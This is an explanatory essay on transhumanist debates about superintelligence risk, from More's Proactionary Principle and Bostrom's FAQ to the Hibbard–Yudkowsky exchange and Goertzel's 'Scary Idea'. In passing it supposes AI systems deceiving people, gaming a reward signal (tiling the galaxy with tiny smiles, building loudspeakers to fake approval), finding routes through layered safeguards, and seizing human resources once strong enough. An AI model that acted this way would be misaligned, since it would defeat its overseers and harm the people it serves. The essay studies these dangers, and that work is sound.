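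Suppose, purely for illustration, that a safe superintelligence would prevent 40 million deaths a year and an unsafe one would kill all 8 billion people. A ten-year delay would then allow 400 million deaths that a safe superintelligence would have prevented, equal to 5 per cent of the population. To save lives overall, the delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by more than 5 percentage points.

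This assumes that the machine would start saving lives as soon as it arrived, that every death counts equally regardless of age, and that the population stays at 8 billion. It also assumes that the delay works everywhere and that no other catastrophe, such as the nanotechnology war Yudkowsky once feared, happens in the meantime. It leaves out future generations. Including them would greatly strengthen the case for delay, because extinction would prevent all later lives, while a ten-year wait need not prevent any.

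Even without counting future generations, 5 points is somewhat high. The calculation attributes all 400 million deaths to the delay, but the machine would have saved those people only if it had turned out safe. If building it immediately carries a 50 per cent chance of extinction, the expected loss from waiting falls to 200 million lives, and the delay needs to reduce the risk by only 2.5 points. But if the chance of extinction is only 1 per cent, a ten-year delay can't save as many lives as it loses on these figures, however much researchers learn.

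The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, called in July for delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, this is the ten-year delay in the example. Someone applying More's principle would have to ask how dangerous superintelligence would be in 2030, and how much of that danger ten more years of work could remove.

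### Cascio's alternative

The futurist Jamais Cascio was dissatisfied with both principles and proposed a third in March 2006. *Cascio's Reversibility Principle* (2006), a blog post that quotes his rule in full, describes it as a compromise. When a useful technology might cause serious harm, Cascio wanted decision makers to have a "strong bias" towards choices they could reverse. Like More, he told them to count the benefits they would lose by not going ahead, and to revisit the decision as they learned more. His main example was genetically modified organisms. He thought engineers should design them so that people could remove them from the environment if something went wrong.

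A halt on superintelligence is easier to justify under Cascio's rule than under More's. A government can lift a ban, but people may be unable to switch off a machine that is much more intelligent than they are. Cascio made reversibility the main consideration in deciding whether to go ahead at all, while More gave priority to irreversible harm only as one of several criteria for choosing among restrictions. Waiting also brings irreversible losses, since people who die in the meantime cannot be revived unless cryonics works, as many Extropians hoped it would.

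Cascio had doubts about his own rule because he was unsure whether people can really reverse such decisions or foresee the outcomes. The blogger who quoted him added that companies would not willingly withdraw a harmful product that made money, that bans would create black markets, and that armed forces would never give up a weapon once they had it. The blogger's objections apply to any restriction on a valuable technology, including one that passed all of More's tests.

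### More's argument with David Wood

More applied his ideas directly to AI in 2023, after the nonprofit Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than the newest version of ChatGPT. Yudkowsky thought the proposal too weak and wanted to shut down the work entirely. Cannon (2023) reports in *AI Apocalypse* that More thought the pause "a terrible idea". He argued that China and Russia would probably not comply, and that a pause would slow medical research. It might also make progress more sudden, because computing power would keep accumulating and developers could use it all at once when the pause ended. But he opposed connecting powerful AI to dangerous systems, wanted companies to be reasonably transparent, and preferred special-purpose AI to general AI. Following that last preference would steer developers away from superintelligence, at least for a time.

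More restated his position in an essay, "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". The futurist David Wood replied in June in *The rise of AI* (Wood, 2023), objecting that More seemed to offer only two choices, stopping AI out of fear or rushing ahead for its benefits. Wood compared humanity to travellers who see a fertile valley beyond a dangerous river. The travellers can look for a safe place to cross, or build a bridge, without giving up the journey.

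More denied that he had ignored this possibility. He pointed out that his essay listed measures that would slow AI development compared with doing nothing. In particular, he wanted to hold the creators and users of AI accountable through insurance and existing liability law, including product recalls.

Wood also disputed how More estimated the danger. More had quoted Rohit Krishnan's list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe, including that the AI is agentic, uncontrollable, deceptive and able to improve itself. If a catastrophe requires all eight, one multiplies their probabilities, so eight independent conditions with a 50 per cent chance each give a combined probability of about 0.4 per cent. Wood replied that one should instead add the probabilities of the many different ways AI could cause a catastrophe, such as hacking, design flaws or unexpected interactions with other AIs.

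Krishnan's method makes the total too low because it treats the conditions as independent. An AI that can improve itself and deceive people is also more likely to be uncontrollable. Wood's simple addition makes the total too high when several failures could happen together. For five independent dangers with a 5 per cent chance each, addition gives 25 per cent, but the chance of at least one is about 23 per cent. This error is much smaller than Krishnan's, so Wood had the stronger argument, provided that each danger on his list could cause a catastrophe by itself.

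More conceded part of the point. He wrote that he had been "uneasy" about multiplying and had ended up listing obstacles to disaster without multiplying them. He agreed that adding made sense for the full range of AI risks, but still thought his approach was mostly appropriate for the scenario in which AI kills everyone.

Wood's remaining objection concerned regulation. He agreed that people should be free to make mistakes that cause local harm, and to learn from them, but he wanted a different approach to mistakes that could cause global ruin. More answered that regulators do not behave as their advocates hope. He expected a central department of AI to stifle useful work and fall under the influence of the industry it was supposed to regulate, and he cited American nuclear regulation as a warning.

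That is a serious objection to a particular kind of agency, but it doesn't answer Wood's distinction. Liability deters a company from causing harm because the victims can sue. After a global catastrophe there might be no victims alive to bring a case and no court to hear it, and a company can't lose more than it owns, however many people it kills. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers refused to cover a dangerous project, but the insurers would then be imposing the advance restriction that More wanted to avoid.

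### The debate of January 2026

More, Vita-More, Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg debated the question again online on 9 January 2026, at an event of Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association. The organisers' announcement, *AI and Human Change*, described the speakers as "longtime friends with different views". An unsigned summary, *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), and Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose author declares a "hardline pro-AI" allegiance, agree on what the main arguments were.

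More argued that a fair account of existential risk must include the risk of not building AI. Everyone alive is dying of ageing, and a sufficiently capable AI might prevent it. This applies clause 5 of his principle to all of humanity. Deaths from ageing are terrible, but they do not end the human species, because people have children. Using "existential risk" for both ageing and extinction obscures this difference.

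Yudkowsky objected to building superintelligence as a "black box", a system whose inner workings its makers don't understand. Max More asked why many AIs, with different training and under different pressures, should all turn against people. Yudkowsky replied that a machine with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to humans, would be as dangerous as a machine with one such goal.

In 1999 Yudkowsky trusted a machine more than an enhanced person because he could read its code. According to *Four Thinkers, One Question*, he later saw some hope in enhancing human intelligence, since many people start out friendly and others can check whether they stay that way. He imagined a hundred very cautious uploads who would modify one member of the group at a time and watch the results. He still wanted a mind that its makers could check, but he no longer expected AI companies to build one.

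Sandberg took a position between the two. He doubted that anyone could prove a complex AI perfectly safe, but thought several imperfect safeguards might be enough, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. If three independent safeguards each miss one danger in ten, together they miss only one in a thousand. But a superintelligence could look for a route through all the holes, so the failures would not be independent. Sandberg conceded that the safeguards would eventually fail, and thought the practical question was whether people could build enough of them.

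Vita-More asked Yudkowsky what he would do about countries that built AI despite an agreement. He described a treaty in which the United States and China agree that nobody may build it. If North Korea defied the ban, the two powers would bomb its data centers with conventional weapons, because they would fear AI more than nuclear war. Mindplex reports that he would count the outcome as a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war.

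Sandberg took the idea seriously because dull, bureaucratic treaties do change how governments behave. He worried more about detection, since making nuclear weapons requires huge enrichment plants, while AI is becoming more efficient and may soon need much less conspicuous equipment. Max More objected that preventing AI everywhere would require a global authoritarian regime, which he considered an existential threat to freedom.

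Under More's principle, the danger of such a regime counts against the treaty, as do the risk of war and the deaths from ageing, but it doesn't rule the treaty out. Yudkowsky attributed the speakers' disagreement to different predictions, "not value differences". He was mostly right, since clause 6 would give More strong grounds for a halt if he thought extinction as likely as Yudkowsky does. But they could agree on every probability and still disagree about how much freedom people should give up to reduce the risk of extinction.

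## How did the World Transhumanist Association treat the danger of AI?

The World Transhumanist Association (WTA) regarded superintelligence both as a possible cause of human extinction and as one of the best protections against other causes. Its short public creed, the Transhumanist Declaration, never named AI as a threat. Nick Bostrom was much more explicit in the WTA's Transhumanist FAQ, where by 2003 he was recommending that people develop superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, and that its builders first show that launching it was the safer choice. Transhumanists agreed much less about how to make superintelligence safe, or whether governments should control it.

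### Two versions of the Declaration

WTA members drafted the Declaration by email in early 1998. On 27 March Bostrom posted a draft to the Extropians' list and asked for comments (Bostrom 1998, *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*). Two days later Tom Morrow, the co-founder of *Extropy*, replied that the draft did not really qualify as a statement of principles and suggested calling it a declaration. On 8 April Bostrom announced a version that would "have to do for now" (Bostrom 1998, *Transhumanist Declaration*).

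Humanity+, as the WTA was later called, adopted a revised version of *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) in March 2009. It credits the 1998 original to 22 people, including Max More, Natasha Vita-More and den Otter, who would soon be arguing with Eliezer Yudkowsky about superintelligence.

An early text with seven clauses survives in the 2005 journal version of Bostrom's history of transhumanism. His bibliography dates it to 2002, but its first clause matches the 1998 draft apart from the spelling of "ageing". The two versions compare as follows on risk:

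| Subject | Early text | March 2009 text |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | Clause 3: being generally open to new technology gives people a better chance of benefiting from it than banning it | No equivalent |
| Disaster | Clause 5: losing the benefits through "unnecessary prohibitions" would be tragic, and so would extinction through a disaster or war | Clause 3: some realistic scenarios lead to the loss of most or all of what people value |
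| Research | Clause 2: systematic research into coming technologies and their long-term consequences | Clause 4: research, and careful thought about how to reduce risks and speed up beneficial uses |
| Priorities | No ranking | Clause 5: reducing existential risks is one of several urgent priorities that need heavy funding |
| Decisions | Clause 6: forums for debate, and a social order that can carry out responsible decisions | Clauses 4 and 6: the same, with added responsibilities to future generations |
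| Artificial minds | Clause 7: their well-being counts | Clause 7: their well-being counts |

The early text treats both over-regulation and extinction as tragedies, although only extinction is irreversible. By 2009 the general preference for openness over bans was gone. The new text doesn't endorse any ban, but someone who wanted to halt work on superintelligence could have signed it comfortably. To sign the earlier text, the same person would have had to rely heavily on the word "generally" in clause 3 to allow an exception.

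Clause 5 of the 2009 text also lists preserving life and health and relieving grave suffering among the urgent priorities, but it doesn't say which priority comes first if a superintelligence might cure ageing and might also kill everyone. Clause 3 warns especially of the "misuse" of technology, a word that fits a terrorist with a virus better than a machine that pursues the wrong goal while its owners use it as they intended.

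Both versions present artificial minds as beings whose welfare matters, and neither presents them as a danger. Concern for their welfare complicates any policy of controlling them, because confining or reshaping a mind may harm it.

### What the FAQ added

The WTA published version 2.1 of the FAQ in October 2003. Bostrom (2003) wrote it to express a broad consensus and thanked nearly a hundred contributors, including Yudkowsky, who helped edit the whole document and commented on many substantive points.

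Bostrom thought that the AI systems of the time, and their near-term successors, posed no threat to human existence, but that a carelessly or maliciously designed superintelligence might have goals "amounting to indifference or hostility to human welfare" and could cause human extinction. He also worried that the first superintelligence might serve only one person or a small group, such as its programmers or the company that paid for it. A machine that could plan better than anyone and quickly invent new technologies might give its owners lasting power over everybody else. Bostrom counted this as an existential risk even if nobody died, because most people would permanently lose the chance of a much better life.

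Bostrom wrote that it would be "unduly optimistic" to put the total risk of existential disaster below 20 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. The figure covers the whole period before people get the opportunity to become posthuman, and includes nanotechnology, engineered diseases, nuclear war and dangers nobody has thought of yet. He gave no separate figure for AI, and admitted that any such estimate was partly subjective.

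His most demanding proposal is in the FAQ's answer about whether superintelligent machines would threaten ordinary people. He wanted friendliness to humans to be the machine's top goal, and he thought its builders "should be required to make a strong case" for launching it. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to switch the machine on, whereas More's Proactionary Principle, published the following year, puts it on whoever wants a restriction.

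The standard is less strict than it first appears, because the builders would only have to show that launching the machine was safer than the alternatives. If a war fought with nanotechnology seemed close, a fairly dangerous machine might meet the standard. Bostrom didn't specify who would judge the builders' case. He used stronger language two years later, when he discussed a proposal by three bioethicists to make inheritable genetic modification of humans a crime against humanity. He disagreed with the proposal, but thought the description could fit anyone who, without a thorough risk analysis and adequate safeguards, created a machine capable of destroying humanity.

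The FAQ also repeats the argument that progress should be fast because so many people die each day. Bostrom calculated that delaying life extension by a week would lead to a million deaths, and he asked supporters of bans and moratoria to consider this carefully. However, he called for maximum speed only "in at least some fields". A reader could accept his figures and still want fast medical research and slow, careful work on superintelligence.

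### Bill Joy and the order of inventions

In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* for relinquishment, meaning that researchers should give up work on robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because some of the future uses were too dangerous. In the FAQ, Bostrom collected the usual replies, which were that a worldwide ban was unrealistic, that the benefits were too large to give up, and that the poorest people might reasonably accept more risk in exchange for a better life. Another reply was that a ban could increase the danger by delaying protective technologies and by weakening those who obeyed it relative to those who didn't.

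These objections are about bans as they would have worked in 2003. Bostrom noted that changes in international relations or surveillance could make a ban easier to verify and enforce.

His alternative was differential technological development, which means trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive. Governments and researchers would slow down harmful technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the harmful ones. In biotechnology, for example, they would promote vaccines, sensors and antiviral drugs while delaying biological weapons. He saw no serious risk from AI until machines approached human ability. At that point, he thought people should promote friendly AI and prevent unfriendly or unreliable systems.

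Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology. He feared microscopic, self-replicating machines designed to destroy. A defence seemed possible but might be harder to build than the weapon, leaving everyone vulnerable until it was ready. A superintelligence could shorten that period by designing the defence faster. He argued that nanotechnology could not help in this way with the risks of superintelligence.

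Invented numbers can illustrate this argument. Suppose superintelligence and nanotechnology each have a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity, but a superintelligence that arrives first and turns out well cuts nanotechnology's risk to 5 per cent. The chance of surviving both is then 76 per cent (0.80 × 0.95) if superintelligence comes first, as Bostrom prefers, and 64 per cent (0.80 × 0.80) if nanotechnology does.

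The advantage shrinks if developers have to rush to finish AI first, and disappears if haste raises AI's own risk to about 33 per cent, because 0.67 × 0.95 is also about 64 per cent. Nanotechnology can't make an AI friendly, but if it came first, researchers might have more years to work out how to do so. If those years reduced AI's risk from 20 to 5 per cent, the two orders would be equally good.

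Bostrom expected nanotechnology to produce computers capable of at least 10²¹ operations per second, while common estimates for the human brain ranged from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷. With that much computing power, somebody might create a superintelligence by trial and error without understanding it. This possibility supports Bostrom's side, because it would make developing nanotechnology first more dangerous than the simple calculation suggests.

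The argument also holds only if nanotechnology is both dangerous and close. Bostrom reported a common guess that the first general-purpose nanotechnology machine, or "assembler", would arrive around 2018, give or take a decade. AI has since advanced much faster than assemblers have. If nanotechnology's risk is only 5 per cent and AI would cut it by the same three-quarters, putting AI first lowers the total risk by only about 3 points. Haste that raises AI's risk from 20 to 23 per cent would cancel that gain. Bostrom's argument is about which technology comes first, so slowing nanotechnology would work as well as hurrying AI.

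### Hughes and public control

Bostrom had not said who would make the builders prove their case. James Hughes, who commented on the FAQ, thought governments should do it. In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he argued for "democratic transhumanism", in which the state regulates new technologies for safety and makes sure everyone can have them. Extropians generally trusted markets to do both.

Hughes applied this to AI in a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco on 8 September 2007. In the transcript, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007), he agreed with the Singularitarians that human-level AI was likely and probably very dangerous. It might magnify the malice or stupidity of the people who controlled it, or develop intentions of its own. But he thought the Singularitarians were too confident that a few programmers could make it friendly, since its motives might drift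 or it might edit them. He said that when he pressed them, they admitted catastrophe was possible but still wanted to go "full speed ahead".

People who worry about nuclear war work on arms control and diplomacy, and he wanted people who worried about AI to do similar work. He suggested starting with the international networks that respond to computer viruses. His example was the Storm Worm, a malicious program that had reportedly infected up to two million computers and was attacking researchers who tried to study it. He said governments could also extend the export controls of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which forty countries had restricted trade in supercomputers and some kinds of software since 1996.

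Hughes suggested licences for more capable machines. He pointed out that a person needs a licence to drive a car and that only governments may own nuclear weapons, so perhaps only governments should own superintelligences above a certain level. He added that some technologies might need an outright ban, and ended by suggesting that it might not always be "better to be dead than to delay the Singularity".

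Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, was in the audience. In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, Bailey (2007) replied that governments were themselves "superhuman psychopaths", responsible for most of the 262 million violent deaths of the twentieth century. He also doubted that anyone could permanently stop dangerous people from building AI in secret. He concluded that everyone should support the Singularity Institute's attempt to build a friendly AI first.

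Bailey's first point is a good reason not to give one government sole control of a superintelligence, but a weaker objection to inspections or a temporary ban, which don't require any government to own one. His own solution also relied on a small private group to use enormous power well, and the FAQ had listed that as an existential risk. His doubt about secret projects is harder to answer. Hughes admitted that an international police force might need AI to detect hostile AI, and might then be unable to control its own. He compared this to taking an elephant into battle.

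Hughes also noticed the conflict between friendliness and the welfare of artificial minds. He asked whether people want to treat other sentient beings by forcing them always to put human interests before their own. He wanted to give the right to vote and own property to machines that could understand and meet the obligations of a democratic society.

### Hibbard and the smiley faces

In a 2001 article, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, proposed a way to make a superintelligence care about people. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then build the result into a more intelligent machine as its basic values. This machine would receive a reward when people were happy and a penalty when they were not, and would learn to act accordingly.

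Yudkowsky criticised this plan in a draft chapter on AI and existential risk, and Hibbard objected. On 6 June 2006 Yudkowsky replied in an email copied to the WTA and Extropian mailing lists. He asked whether a superintelligence with Hibbard's values would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. He argued that the machine could not have made such pictures during its training, so no trainer would have taught it that they didn't count. By the time it could make them, it would be too powerful to correct, and the many tiny smiles would far outweigh people's frowns.

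For comparison, Yudkowsky told a story about an American army project. Researchers trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs, but it learned to recognise cloudy days instead, because both rules fitted the training pictures. He argued that a neural network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake.

Hibbard replied that he had never proposed using such a primitive network, and that a superintelligence would recognise people better than people do. He had also changed the plan in a 2004 paper, which suggested that the machine should keep learning what happiness is and check its understanding against human agreement. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, arguing that a machine that sought signs of agreement might build tiny molecular loudspeakers to say "Yes! Good job!"

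On 15 June Hibbard published a longer answer, which quoted Yudkowsky's further replies. Yudkowsky now distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them. He argued that any clever machine can tell a smile from a drawing of one, but whether it puts both in the category it tries to increase depends on how it learned the category, and more intelligence doesn't settle that. Hibbard answered that people agree very widely about what a human is. He argued that a machine intelligent enough to rule the world could learn this consensus, and would do so if it was rewarded for agreeing with people.

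Hibbard was right that a superintelligence would probably know what people mean by "happiness", but it could know this without wanting it. His answer assumes that engineers can reward real agreement and not just the signs of it, which was the problem Yudkowsky had raised. But the tank story shows only that training can go wrong in this way, and Yudkowsky offered no working alternative. Hibbard thought nobody could prove that a machine would stay friendly forever, so "more likely" was about the best anyone could achieve.

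In the same exchange, Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't think of any positive proposal in his *Creating Friendly AI* that he still considered correct. Three years earlier, the FAQ had cited that work as its only reference on building a superintelligence that would not threaten people.

### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

By 2010 the disagreement had reached the organisation's board. Ben Goertzel, its chair, was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's. Michael Vassar, who led the Singularity Institute, was also on the board. The Institute had helped fund Goertzel's project in 2008, but many of its supporters now told him they hoped he would fail, because success might kill everyone.

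He answered them on 29 October. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity. The "Scary Idea" was the much stronger claim that it very probably would, unless its makers had something close to a proof that their design was safe. He couldn't find a clear argument for this anywhere, so he reconstructed one from four premises:

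1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon lose them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, it will probably improve itself very fast, and people will be unable to stop it.
4. Unless its makers have proved the design friendly, such a machine will probably not respect people's right to exist.

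Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. He argued that human values had changed throughout history without collapsing. He thought a sudden jump in intelligence was possible but very unlikely until a machine had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected fairly gradual progress up to that point. He also thought safety probably couldn't be proven, because physics might change, nobody could define "safety" precisely enough, and any practical mind would be somewhat unpredictable.

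Goertzel suggested that greater intelligence might bring greater empathy, although he wasn't sure. In a LessWrong thread on his essay, one commenter went further and argued that a machine without empathy would lose the benefits of cooperating with people indefinitely. Another brought up comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with others. A commenter called Nesov replied that this shows only that trading with people is better than ignoring them. The machine would gain more by turning them into something more useful, if it could do so with little effort. If trade with a town brought the machine 1 unit of value a year, for example, and the town's land, energy and atoms would bring it 100, it would do much better to take the town. Nesov's reply is convincing if the machine is indifferent to people and strong enough to take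 what it wants. Goertzel doubted that a machine would reach that position before people had learned a lot about it.

His own plan was for researchers to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Earlier that month, he had estimated that a team of 33 could build such a toddler in about five years for $25 million. He worried more about cruel people misusing these early systems than about the systems themselves. Like Yudkowsky ten years before, he also thought of his family. He wrote that "you're killing my grandma" if you hold back beneficial AGI because of speculative fears.

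Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's director, began a public dialogue with Goertzel in January 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012) starts from beliefs the two shared, including that involuntary death is bad and that technology could prevent it. They disagreed about how much anyone could safely learn by experiment.

Goertzel's plan is sensible if early systems are weak enough to study and reveal how later ones will behave. Once researchers understood the early systems, he wrote, humanity could decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. But he wrote in the same essay that humanity was "not going to voluntarily halt technological progress" whatever anyone did. If he was right, humanity would not pause even if the experiments showed that it needed to.
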